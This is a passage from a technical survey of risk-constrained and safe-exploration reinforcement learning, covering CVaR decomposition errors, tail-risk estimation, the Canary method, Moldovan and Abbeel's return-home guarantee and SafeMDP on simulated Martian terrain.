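The drawback is that the threshold can take any value, so the augmented problem has infinitely many states even if the original has four. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) handles this with a grid of budgets. Its algorithm learns a value for every state, action and budget on the grid, then tries each budget as the starting one and keeps the one with the best CVaR. This search over starting budgets has to be repeated for each α.

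### Tracking a risk level instead

In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a method that seemed to avoid both drawbacks. The agent tracks a risk level instead of the accumulated cost. The risk level is the fraction of worst outcomes that matters from the current state onwards. It always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to divide into a grid. One table of values was also supposed to give the best policy for every starting α.

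Researchers using this method usually maximise rewards, so CVaR here is the average over the worst fraction α of returns, and higher is better. It equals the expected return after an imaginary adversary makes bad runs more likely, multiplying the probability of any run by at most 1/α. The adversary can make these changes step by step. If it multiplies the probability of the next state by ξ, the risk level there becomes αξ. At α = 0.5, for example, doubling the probability of a state raises its risk level to 1. The adversary then can't change any later probabilities, so the agent should consider only the average return from there.

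This calculation gives the correct CVaR for a fixed policy that does not depend on the risk level. Chow and colleagues extended it by letting the agent choose the best action for each combination of state and risk level, and many later papers adopted their method. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this method can give the wrong answer however fine the grid is.

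Their counterexample has one decision and α = 0.5. Half of all runs start in state 2, which pays 10. The other half start in state 1, where the agent chooses between two actions:

- Action 1 pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.
- Action 2 pays 0.

With action 2, the worst half of runs are those that start in state 1, so CVaR is 0. With action 1, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but Chow and colleagues' program gives 4.

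The error comes from the order of the choices. The table shows the adversary's expected return for three of the weights it could put on state 1.

| Weight on state 1 | Agent takes action 1 | Agent takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 0 |

A real agent must choose an action first, and CVaR then uses the weight that is worst for that action. The smallest values in the two columns are −14 and 0, so the agent should take action 2 and get 0. The program reverses this order by taking the larger value in each row, as if the agent could see the weight before choosing, and then finding the smallest of these values. The result is 4, and no other weight gives less. Hau and colleagues attribute the error to an assumption in earlier proofs that the two orders always give the same result.

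Hau and colleagues give a second example, with three actions, in which overestimating the value leads the program to choose the wrong action. At α = 0.5, the program computes a CVaR of 100 and selects one of two actions whose true CVaR is 0. It never selects the third action, which is the best, with a CVaR of 50. Increasing one of the rewards makes the loss arbitrarily large. The error affects several published algorithms and at least one application, to motion planning for automated vehicles.

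Methods that add accumulated cost or reward to the state are not affected. Hau and colleagues also prove that a risk-level method does work for VaR. The VaR formula maximises over how the permitted probability is divided among the next states, and the agent also maximises over its actions, so the order of the two choices makes no difference.

### Why the risk levels cannot be repaired

Hau and colleagues' examples did not show whether a better algorithm could fix the method. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025; revised 2026) first explains the failure using the three-action example. At α = 0.5, the program produces a policy that takes action 1 in state 1 if the risk level is above 0.5, and action 2 otherwise. It calculates that the adversary will leave the starting probabilities unchanged, so the risk level in state 1 stays at 0.5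 and the agent takes action 2.

Under action 2, however, the worst half of runs are exactly those that pass through state 1. The true CVaR puts all its weight on these runs, which requires a risk level of 1 in state 1. At that level, the policy would take action 1 instead. So no risk level in state 1 both gives the worst runs their correct weight and leads the policy to take action 2.

Godbout and Durand prove that this holds in general for deterministic policies. The value the program computes for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, and the two are equal only if a consistent set of risk levels exists. A search for the highest value therefore tends to favour policies whose CVaR the program overestimates. Policies that ignore the risk level have no such gap, which is why the calculation is correct for them.

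Their impossibility result shows that a single policy cannot always be optimal for every starting α. In the same example, the best choices in state 1 are action 2 for α = 0.25, action 3 for α = 0.5 and action 1 for α = 0.75. The correct risk level in state 1 is 0.5 for each of these policies, so a single policy would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same risk level. This is true whatever algorithm produces the policy, so Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each α that matters, as methods based on accumulated reward already do.

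### Too few bad runs to learn from

These calculations all assume that the agent knows the distribution of costs. A learning agent has to estimate it from a batch of runs, and tail risks are the hardest part to estimate. In 100 runs of the policy that costs 0, 40 or 1,000, there is a 0.37 probability that no run costs 1,000. If none does and four runs cost 40, the estimated CVaR at α = 0.05 is 32, while the true value is 232. There is a 0.26 probability that at least two runs cost 1,000, which makes the estimate at least 400. The agent could therefore loosen its behaviour after one batch and tighten it after the next, even though the distribution of costs had not changed.

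Tangri and Calliess compare estimators by their relative variance, which is the variance divided by the square of the quantity being estimated. They consider two standard ways to enforce a chance constraint, an indicator cost and CVaR. The indicator cost is 1 for each run that exceeds the limit, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's treatment of error states. Its relative variance is roughly proportional to 1/(pN), where p is the probability of a violation and N is the number of runs. For CVaR, the relative variance is roughly proportional to 1/(αN), because only the worst fraction α of the runs contributes. For a fixed number of runs, both grow without bound as the constraint becomes stricter.

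For the same reason, guarantees require more simulation as α, the worst fraction of outcomes that CVaR averages over, gets smaller. Zhang and colleagues studied a planner that searches a tree of simulated futures under a CVaR cap. Their safety theorem requires a number of visits to each node proportional to 1/α², so reducing α from 5% to 1% multiplies the required visits by 25.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) tries to get more from each batch of runs by optimising a weighted sum of CVaR and the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. The two quantities are equal, but the VaR term can use data from every run, not only the worst ones.

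Poor estimates can also make an agent too cautious. McCarthy and colleagues used a maze with a short path, where a guard occasionally caused a very high cost, and a longer path with a fixed, acceptable cost. When the guard was rare enough, an agent with a CVaR cap took neither path and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues think the agent overestimated the cost of the long path and so did not explore it enough to correct the mistake.

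### Replacing the tail with the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess's own method, Canary, does not estimate the tail at all. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can exceed its mean μ by a given amount, whatever its distribution. If σ is the standard deviation of the total cost and the limit ℓ is above μ, then

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

Requiring the right side to be at most α and rearranging gives

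μ + σ√(1/α − 1) ≤ ℓ.

At α = 0.02, the square root in the Cantelli constraint is exactly 7, so the mean cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs were normally distributed, about two would be enough. The extra margin is needed because the constraint assumes nothing about the distribution. For the policy that costs 0, 40 or 1,000, σ is about 100. At α = 0.05, the left side of the constraint is about 446, while the policy's CVaR is 232 and its VaR is 0. Any policy that meets the Cantelli constraint also meets the CVaR cap, and any policy that meets the CVaR cap meets the chance constraint, but each stricter constraint excludes some acceptable policies.

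The Cantelli estimates have an advantage because every run with a nonzero cost helps to estimate the mean and variance. Their relative variance is roughly proportional to 1/(fN), where f is the probability that a run has any cost, and it does not grow as α shrinks.

To learn the variance step by step, the agent again needs the accumulated cost in its state. Without discounting, a step with cost c adds c² + 2yc to the square of the total, where y is the cost so far. If a run has costs of 3 and then 4, the first step adds 9 and the second adds 16 + 24 = 40, which gives 49, the square of 7. Canary then improves the policy in small updates. If no small update can meet the constraints, it sets reward aside and first reduces the mean cost if that is too high, and otherwise reduces the Cantelli bound.

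Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks, training each method 30 times with a permitted violation probability of 2%. EcoAnt is a four-legged robot with a limited battery, in PointGoal an agent must reach a target while avoiding hazards, and IcyLake is a four-by-four grid with icy squares. The table compares Canary with two methods that also use small, restricted updates. It gives averages over the second half of training and the share of runs whose average violation probability was within the 2% limit.

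| Task | Constraint | Violation probability | Training runs within limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Cantelli (Canary) | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | Indicator | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal | Cantelli (Canary) | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | Indicator | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | Cantelli (Canary) | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
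| IcyLake | CVaR | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake | Indicator | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary had the lowest violation probability on every task and the lowest reward of these three methods. On PointGoal, the CVaR method stayed within the limit just as often and earned 60% more reward. The loss of reward was largest on EcoAnt, where an unconstrained agent earned 1,321 and exceeded the limit in 69% of runs.

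The results support Canary's large safety margin better than its guarantee. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, the Cantelli constraint was still slightly violated at the end of every training run. The mean cost was typically 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations below the limit, not the required 7, and the agents kept violations within 2% only because the inequality overstates the danger for most distributions. Canary's theoretical bound on how far an update can break the constraint becomes infinite without discounting, and the experiments did not discount costs. The large margin was still useful on EcoAnt, where a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have predicted about one violation in a billion runs, and the actual rate was about two million times higher.

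Canary's stability depends on frequent costs. EcoAnt incurs a cost for battery use at every step, so f is close to 1. If the rover incurs a cost only when it falls into a crater, f equals p and the Cantelli estimates are as unreliable as the indicator's. To benefit from the method, the rover's designer would need a cost that gives earlier warning, such as one for driving close to the edge. The constraint would then limit the rover's time near the edge, and the designer would still have to work out how often that leads to a fall.

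## Moldovan and Abbeel's exploration that keeps a way back

Every cap described so far requires a cost function, so the designer has to specify the harm in advance. Moldovan and Abbeel instead let the agent go anywhere it can probably get back from.

### Recalling the agent at a random time

Suppose the rover's owner may call it home at any moment. Until then, the rover follows an outward policy, π_o. After the recall it switches to a return policy, π_r, whose only aim is to reach the home state s₀. The outward policy is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies

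E_β[ E_{π_o}[ P(π_r reaches s₀ from s_T) ] ] ≥ δ.

Here T is the time of the recall and s_T is the rover's state at that time. The innermost term is the probability of getting home from that state. The expectation around it averages over the states the rover may be in when it is recalled, and E_β averages over the MDPs that are possible under the rover's belief β. The user chooses the safety level δ.

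Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, though a fixed recall time also works.

In the rover example, the rim is home and there is a one in five chance that driving east is irreversible. Suppose the policy is to drive east and wait. At γ = 0.99, the recall comes before the move with probability 0.01, while the rover is still at home. Otherwise, the rover can return with probability 0.8. The policy's safety level is therefore 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.802.

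If every MDP possible under the belief is ergodic, every policy is δ-safe for any δ, so the safety condition has no effect. Otherwise, δ = 1 is usually too strict, because some unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break the system.

### Why simpler definitions fail

Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample to the approach of marking each state and action as safe or unsafe and forbidding the unsafe ones. It has a start state S, a neighbouring state B and a sink E that the agent cannot leave. One policy goes to B, takes a single action with a 0.2 chance of leading to E, and then repeats only harmless actions, so it is safe at a level of 0.8. Another policy goes to B and keeps repeating an action that has a 0.1 chance of leading to E each time, so it is certain to end there eventually.

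Both policies take the same action in S and pass through B, so no label on that action or that state could be right for both. The number of times the agent takes a risk also matters. If each risk carried a 0.2 chance of entering the sink, an agent that took it ten times would have only a 0.11 chance of avoiding the sink.

The definition requires one return policy for all the possible worlds. A weaker condition would require only that each world contain some way back, which could differ between worlds. In the counterexample to this condition, the way back from B leads through state U in one world and through state L in the other, and the two worlds are equally likely. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so if the wrong choice is a dead end, any single return policy succeeds with a probability of at most 0.5.

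Averaging the possible worlds into one MDP and checking for a way back there can overstate the chance of return. Suppose the slope out of a basin is equally likely to be firm, in which case every attempt to climb it succeeds, or loose, in which case every attempt fails. The rover has a 0.5 chance of getting out, however many times it tries. In the averaged MDP, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 regardless of earlier attempts, so the rover would get out within ten attempts with probability 0.999.

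Moldovan and Abbeel give a three-state example in which a policy is unsafe under the belief but safe in the averaged MDP. They criticise two earlier safe-exploration methods, from 2008 and 2011, for judging safety from the best estimate of the transition probabilities and ignoring its uncertainty.

### Checking a policy is as hard as 3-SAT

The full definition is NP-hard to apply exactly. The proof uses 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas made of three-term clauses, such as "A or B or not C". The problem is to decide whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every clause has at least one true term.

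Moldovan and Abbeel turn the formula into a map:

1. The agent's home is a state D, from which it can go to a state S.
2. The way back from S crosses one column of states for each clause. A column has three states, one for each term, and the agent chooses which of them to enter.
3. The agent can move on from a state only if the corresponding term is true.
4. Under the belief, every combination of truth values is equally likely.

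The agent goes to S and waits for the recall. It has a chance of returning only if some combination of truth values lets it cross every column, and any such combination solves the formula. If a formula with 20 variables has exactly one solution, the agent's chance of returning is about one in a million, which the planner has to distinguish from zero.

The proof shows that it is hard to check whether a given policy is δ-safe. The theorem as stated is that it is hard to decide whether any δ-safe policy exists, but on this map one always does, because the agent can stay at D. The proof's result still makes exact planning hard, because a planner with an exploration bonus only at S would have to solve the formula to decide whether the agent may go there.

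In October 2026, OpenAI proved that 3-SAT can be solved in less than exponential time. The algorithm that Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, is still far slower than polynomial, and nobody knows a polynomial one.

The task is computationally hard because the transition probabilities are unknown. In a 2011 workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel gave an earlier proof of hardness, based on the Hamiltonian path problem, and showed that the task becomes a linear program when the probabilities are known. The algorithm in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) also has an NP-hard step, equivalent to the clique problem, and solves it approximately.

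### Average terrain with a correction

Moldovan and Abbeel replace the exact condition with a stricter one that a planner can compute. They return to the averaged MDP, which tends to make traps look escapable, and subtract enough from its value to cover the largest error that averaging could cause.

Let P(s′) be the unknown probability that a move leads to s′, and p(s′) its average under the belief. Let V(s′) be the probability of getting home from s′, which also differs between worlds. Replacing P(s′) by p(s′) leaves out the term

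E_β[(P(s′) − p(s′)) V(s′)].

This term is negative when the worlds in which the agent is likely to reach s′ are also the worlds in which s′ is a bad place to be. Its exact size depends on the policy and is hard to compute. But V(s′) always lies between 0 and 1, so in the worst case it is 1 wherever P(s′) is below its average and 0 everywhere else. Adding up the worst cases for all possible next states gives the correction:

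σ = Σ_{s′} E_β[min(0, P(s′) − p(s′))].

The planner adds σ, which is never positive, to the reward for the move. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that any policy's value in the corrected averaged MDP is never higher than its true average value under the belief. A policy whose value in the corrected MDP is at least δ is therefore δ-safe.

In their grid worlds, a move either always succeeds or always fails, depending on heights that the rover may not have seen. Let q be the probability that it succeeds. With probability 1 − q, the rover's chance of reaching the next square is 0 instead of the average q, which contributes −q(1 − q). With probability q, its chance of staying put is 0 instead of the average 1 − q, which contributes the same amount. The total is

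σ = −2q(1 − q).

The correction is zero when there is no uncertainty about whether the move will succeed, about −0.02 at q = 0.99, and largest in size, −0.5, at q = 0.5.

Suppose that the only way home includes one uncertain move with q = 0.8. In the averaged MDP, a rover that fails stays where it is and tries again, and the correction applies to every attempt. Its value v therefore satisfies

v = −2q(1 − q) + q + (1 − q)v,

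which gives v = 1 − 2(1 − q).

| Calculation | Probability of getting home at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| True value under the belief | 0.8 |
| Averaged MDP without a correction | 1 |
| Averaged MDP with the full correction | 0.6 |
| Averaged MDP with half the correction | 0.8 |

The bound gives a probability of failure of 0.4, twice the actual 0.2. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their grid worlds, where half the correction would have been enough.

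The gap between the true probability of getting home and the bound widens with every further uncertain move, because each one lowers the bound by another 2(1 − q). With two moves at q = 0.8 that depend on independent heights, the true probability is 0.64 and the bound is 0.2. With three, the bound is negative. For a plan that keeps the rover away from home nearly all the time, a safety level of 0.98 allows only about a 1% total chance of blockage on the way back.

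The calculation is also conservative because the return policy it finds depends only on the rover's position. Under that policy, a rover that meets an obstacle keeps trying the same move, although a real rover could look for another route.

### The way back first, then the way out

The safety condition involves both the outward and return policies, but the planner can find them separately. Improving the chance of getting home from any state can only make the outward policy safer, so the best return policy does not depend on where the rover goes.

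**Step one** is to solve an ordinary MDP that uses the average transition probabilities. The rover receives a reward of 1 for reaching home, which ends the run, and σ for every move before that. The solution gives the return policy and, for each state s, a lower bound v*(s) on the probability of getting home.

**Step two** is a constrained MDP for the outward policy. The planner maximises the discounted sum of rewards and exploration bonuses, subject to

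E[ Σₜ γᵗ ((1 − γ) v*(sₜ) + γσ(sₜ, aₜ)) ] ≥ δ.

The factor (1 − γ)γᵗ is the probability that the recall comes at step t, so the first term averages the chance of getting home over all recall times. The σ term allows for uncertainty about the outward journey. Moldovan and Abbeel solve this step with Altman's linear program over occupation measures. The constraint does not change the objective, so it can be added to any method that explores using bonuses, including R-MAX.

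The solution usually randomises between actions, and in the experiments this sometimes made the rover wander and explore inefficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore made it take the safest action among those with positive probability under the plan. After each action, the rover updates its belief, recomputes the bonuses and corrections, and solves both problems again. It stops when no bonuses are left.

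### Experiments on small grids

In the first experiment, a simulated rover explored rectangular grids and could climb at most one level at a time. On entering a square, it saw the heights of all the surrounding squares. The bonus for a move was proportional to the number of unseen squares it would reveal. Moldovan and Abbeel call the unrestricted explorer with this bonus "adapted R-MAX".

In one grid, the restricted rover avoided irreversible moves and uncovered the whole map, while adapted R-MAX got stuck before it had finished. In another, the restricted rover at first did not move south-east because it had not found a way back. It found one after seeing more of the map from elsewhere, and reclassified the move as safe. Adapted R-MAX made its second move without checking for a way back. That move happened to be safe, but the third left it stuck.

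A third grid shows the effect of δ. The bonuses were much higher to the east, but the way back from there depended on an unseen square, and one of that square's five possible heights would block it. The true safety of going east was therefore 0.8, but the bound put it at 0.6, so the rover went east only when δ was 0.6 or lower.

Randomisation would have allowed more exploration. At δ = 0.8, a plan that goes east about half the time and otherwise stays at home has an average chance of return of roughly (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8. But a rover that always takes the plan's safest action stays at home.

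Moldovan and Abbeel also compared explorers on randomly generated grids of 10 × 10 to 40 × 40 squares, with 1,000 runs at the smallest size and 20 at the largest. They varied the number of traps and dead ends by turning some squares into walls. The safety constraint increased the share of the grid that the rover uncovered.

### Experiments on simulated Martian terrain

The second experiment used a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 5,000 20-metre squares. Moldovan and Abbeel modelled the rover on the Mars Science Laboratory and allowed only moves on slopes between −45 and 5 degrees. Over 20 horizontal metres, the rover can descend 20 metres but climb only about 1.75, so it can go down many slopes that it can't climb back up.

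The rover started with a belief based on satellite measurements, which are accurate to about a quarter of a metre. It could measure heights from a distance, with an error that grew from about a millimetre directly beneath it to about 10 centimetres at 100 metres. The bonus rewarded it for reducing its uncertainty about the height map. The belief used normal distributions for the heights, which always leave some probability of an impassable slope, so safe exploration at δ = 1 was impossible.

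Each run lasted 15,000 steps. Moldovan and Abbeel judged how much the rover had learned by the drop in entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the map.

| Exploration | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| Unrestricted | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

Even at the strictest of these levels, the rover learned more than twice as much as the unrestricted rover, and at δ = 0.70 it learned eleven times as much. The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, where it could learn little in its remaining steps. A restricted rover gave up some attractive bonuses early on but could keep moving.

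An exploration bonus does not reliably keep a rover out of a crater, even though a trapped rover collects few further bonuses. The planner calculates future bonuses in the averaged MDP, where a slope that the rover may never be able to climb looks like one it will climb after a few attempts. A safety constraint calculated from the same averages has the same flaw. When Moldovan and Abbeel imposed such a constraint at 0.98 without the correction for uncertainty, the rover did as badly as the unrestricted one.

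Relaxing the constraint by lowering δ from 0.98 to 0.70 made entropy fall almost five times as much, but removing the constraint gave the worst result. The best level of caution must lie between these extremes and will depend on the terrain. Moldovan and Abbeel report one entropy figure for each level, without a spread across repeated runs, so chance may account for part of the differences.

The planning times look modest for this application. A signal takes 16.6 minutes to arrive, during which the rover can drive about 20 metres, or one square, at top speed. Eleven seconds of planning per square adds about 1% to that time. Planning time matters more for faster systems. At δ = 0.98, planning for all 15,000 steps took about 24 hours, compared with less than 7 for unrestricted exploration.

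Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, object that solving a large linear program at every step is computationally demanding even for small state spaces. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, also requires a way back but finds it with a search that takes less computation. Other methods plan repeatedly over a limited horizon. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes work from 2025 by Prajapat and colleagues that uses this approach to ensure the agent can always return to a safe state.

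### What the guarantee covers over a whole run

Moldovan and Abbeel explain the safety level with a robot helicopter, which will be able to land safely with probability δ whenever its operators end the experiment. This example describes a single δ-safe policy with a fixed home. But their algorithm makes a new plan at every step, taking the agent's current state as the home state s₀. A rover that has driven 50 squares from its landing site therefore has a separate guarantee for each plan, which covers getting back to where the rover was when it made that plan.

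Together, these guarantees are weaker than any one of them alone. If each of 50 plans at δ = 0.98 used its full 2% allowance, and the risks were independent, the probability of avoiding every irreversible step would be 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.36. Without independence, the only general bound on the total risk is the sum of the allowances, 50 × 2% = 100%, which guarantees nothing. To keep the total risk over 15,000 steps below 2%, each plan would need an allowance of about 1.3 in a million. Moldovan and Abbeel limited the precision of their linear programs to one in a million to avoid numerical problems, so their solver could barely have represented such a constraint.

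For this reason, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) consider a high probability of safety at each step a weak guarantee in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*. They instead require that, with high probability, the agent avoids danger for the whole run, however long it lasts.

The rover's actual risk was probably well below these figures. Moves over terrain it has already measured use none of the allowance. Each allowance covers a whole plan, but the rover carries out only the first action before it looks around and plans again. It also picks the safest action in the plan, and the correction overstates the danger. On a finite map the rover eventually runs out of unknown terrain, so the risk does not have to recur forever. These are reasons to expect a low risk, but none of them bounds the risk over the whole run. Counting how many runs ended in a trap would have tested this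 more directly, but Moldovan and Abbeel instead report how much the rovers explored.

Because the home state moves, once a rover has slid into a crater, the next plan uses the crater floor as home. The rover can move around the floor and return to its starting point there, so it meets the constraint even at δ = 1. The algorithm does not detect that the earlier guarantee has failed.

Keeping the landing site as the home state would fix this but would not protect the whole run. A rover could take a 2% risk, find the way back open, and then start its next plan with another 2% allowance. The allowance would have to shrink as the rover used it, like the residual caps in Haviv's example. With a fixed home, bad news may also leave the rover with no plan that meets the constraint, a problem Schreyer and Held describe for climate targets. For such cases, the workshop paper proposes ignoring exploration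 and maximising the chance of getting home.

Even a single plan offers less protection than it may seem to. Turchetta and colleagues describe the guarantee as holding at every time step. Each step does have a new guarantee, but it is an average over possible recall times, in which later times count for less. At γ = 0.999, as in the Mars experiment, the probability that the recall comes after more than 3,900 steps is about 2%. A plan that keeps the rover perfectly safe for 3,900 steps and then drives it into a crater therefore meets a safety level of 0.98, though frequent replanning may prevent the rover from ever carrying out the last part.

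### What the rover has to know beforehand

The safety level is a probability under the agent's belief. In the grid where the way back had a 0.8 chance of being open, the rover assumed that all five heights were equally likely. If the height that blocks the way were twice as common as the rover believed, the true chance would be 0.6. The correction σ doesn't fix this, because it only accounts for the error from averaging over the belief, not for errors in the belief itself.

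The belief also has to link what the rover observes in one place to moves it could make in another. If a rover could learn about a move only by trying it, it would always have to leave before finding out whether it could return. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover avoids this because it can see heights from a distance, and a square's height determines whether the rover can enter it from any side and where it can go next. They consider learning about moves before making them critical for safety. Most earlier work treated the uncertainty about each move as independent of the others because this makes planning easier.

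The rover knows the climbing rule from the start and uses it to infer from heights which moves are possible. Roderick and colleagues consider this the method's main assumption, because the agent must already have a function that gives the transition probabilities from observable features of the terrain. On Mars the feature is the slope, and the function assumes that the rover can climb any slope up to 5 degrees. Suppose that a 3-degree slope is covered in loose sand and the wheels slip. The rover could measure the slope's height to the millimetre, classify the way back as certain and get stuck at the bottom. Its belief assigns zero probability to this outcome, so no value of δ would prevent it.

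### Harm that leaves the agent able to return

Moldovan and Abbeel's workshop paper gives the example of a personal robot that has to explore a home to become efficient but should not damage objects or hurt people. If the robot's state is only its position, the return condition permits all of this harm, because none of it affects the robot's ability to return. For example, the robot can still drive back to its charger after knocking over a vase.

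The designer could add the vase to the state description, so that home would be the charger with the vase intact and no policy could return the robot there once the vase was broken. But the robot would also be unable to return after using up some detergent or throwing away a newspaper, so the condition would forbid much of its work. It would still permit harm that heals, such as an injury from which someone recovers, because the robot could then reach its home state again.

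The condition also doesn't limit how long the return can take. A return policy that takes a year satisfies it as well as one that takes a minute, even if the agent's battery lasts only a day. Moldovan and Abbeel suggest a stricter version that requires the agent to return within a fixed number of steps.

Their method can also combine the return condition with other constraints, each with its own level. One limits the probability of leaving states that an expert has marked as safe. For a helicopter, experienced pilots could specify the angles, positions and speeds from which it would land safely if the controls were shut down. Another sets a minimum expected reward, which would suit a chemical plant that has to cover its costs while testing new settings. Roderick and colleagues include the protection in the return condition itself, counting an action as safe only if the agent can get back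 without doing anything dangerous on the way. Somebody has to tell their agent in advance which actions cause immediate harm, just as somebody has to list the harms for a cap on risk.

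## Exploring outward from states known to be safe

Turchetta and colleagues designed SafeMDP for an agent that isn't told in advance what is harmful. The agent starts in a few states its designer knows to be safe, measures how safe they are, and uses the measurements to estimate the safety of nearby states.

Every agent needs some starting knowledge of this kind. It has no measurements before its first move, so someone must already know of at least one safe action. Like Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, the agent also needs a way to apply what it observes in one place to other places.

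### How SafeMDP judges an unvisited state

Every state s has a safety value r(s), and the agent may enter only states where r(s) is at least a threshold h. The agent does not know these values but can take noisy measurements of them. Each action has only one possible next state, which the agent knows in advance.

SafeMDP estimates the safety values with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any group of states are jointly normal. A formula called a kernel sets how strongly the values at two states are correlated. The correlation usually weakens with distance, so a measurement reduces uncertainty most at nearby states. After each measurement, every state s has an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s). The algorithm assumes that the true value lies within √β standard deviations of the estimate, so a larger β makes the agent more cautious.

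The designer also supplies a smoothness bound L, the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance. Suppose the threshold is 0, L is 2 per square, and the value at the rover's square is at least 5. The values one and two squares away must then be at least 3 and 1, so those squares are safe. The value three squares away could be as low as −1, so that square is not guaranteed to be safe.

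A new state joins the set that the agent may enter only if it meets three conditions:

- The calculation above shows that its safety value is at least h.
- The agent can reach it in one move from the existing set.
- The agent can get back from it to the existing set, passing only through states that the calculation shows to be safe.

The last condition keeps the rover out of craters that it could not leave.

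The agent then enlarges the set in rounds:

1. It looks for states in the set where a favourable measurement could prove a further state safe. Turchetta and colleagues call these expanders.
2. It travels to the most uncertain expander by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement.
3. It updates the Gaussian process and applies the three conditions again.
4. It stops when it knows the safety value of every remaining expander to within a tolerance ε.

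The agent can always travel safely between any two states in the set, including its starting states. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, by contrast, uses its current position as home each time it makes a new plan.

### What the theorem requires

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, the agent never enters a state below the threshold, however long it explores, and finds the whole region it can safely reach, up to the tolerance ε, after a finite number of measurements. The user chooses p, which bounds the probability of failure over the entire run, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's method allows a new probability of failure for each plan.

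The proof assumes that the moves are known and deterministic, that L is correct, and that the measurement noise is bounded and averages zero. The initial states must be safe, and the agent must be able to travel between any two of them without leaving the initial set. A single safe state where the agent can wait is enough. The designer must also know a bound B on how rough the safety function is, as measured by the kernel.

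The required caution is extreme. At measurement t, the theorem sets

β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/p),

where γ is the most information that t measurements could give about the safety function. With p = 0.05 and γ = 1, even the first measurement needs a margin of about 90 standard deviations. Precision is expensive too, since halving ε at least quadruples the number of measurements in the bound.

### SafeMDP on Martian terrain

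Turchetta and colleagues tested the algorithm on a real height map of Mars, 120 metres by 70, divided into squares one metre wide. Their simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 degrees, which allows a rise of 47 centimetres per move. They assigned safety values to moves rather than squares, so driving down a slope could be safe when driving back up was not. The map included a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave.

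They compared SafeMDP with four simpler explorers, running each for 525 rounds or until it attempted an unsafe move.

| Explorer | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| No check for a way back | Soon had no safe path to its next target |
| Check for a way back, but no safety threshold | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |
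| Both checks, but no expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

The explorer without a safety threshold failed because its map of possible moves modeled Mars as flat, so every square appeared to have a way back.

The results show why an agent needs both checks, but they do not test the theorem. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which gives a margin of 1.4 standard deviations, and a normally distributed value falls more than that far below its mean about 8% of the time. They also used the Gaussian process alone to decide which moves were safe, using L only to choose expanders, and had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good exploration. The rover stayed safe on this map with far less caution than the proof requires, but one map cannot show how often it would do so elsewhere.

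### Adding a reward

SafeMDP only maps the safe region, but an agent's owner usually wants it to perform a task there. Wachi and Sui (2020) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the safest policy is often to stay put. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe region and then maximises reward inside it. The reward function is also unknown, so the agent estimates it with a second Gaussian process.

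SNO-MDP keeps two versions of the safe region. The pessimistic one contains states that meet SafeMDP's three conditions, and the agent may visit only these. The optimistic one contains every state that might still prove safe, so anything outside it is almost certainly unsafe. Comparing the two shows where further exploration could still enlarge the pessimistic region. A variant called ES² ends the first stage early to reach a good policy sooner.

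Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the agent obeys the safety threshold and learns a nearly optimal policy. They keep SafeMDP's main assumptions, including deterministic moves, an initial safe set and a correct smoothness bound, and add a similar smoothness assumption for the reward.

### Practising where a mistake is harmless

Roderick and colleagues allow actions whose outcomes are random, with unknown probabilities. Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), learns about a dangerous action by trying a similar one somewhere safe. They compare this to a tightrope walker practising on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings.

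The designer has to say which actions are similar. For two state-action pairs, the designer matches each possible next state of one with a next state of the other and gives an upper bound Δ on the sum of the differences between the matched probabilities. If the practice rope and the real rope are identical, each position on one matches the same position on the other, and Δ is 0.

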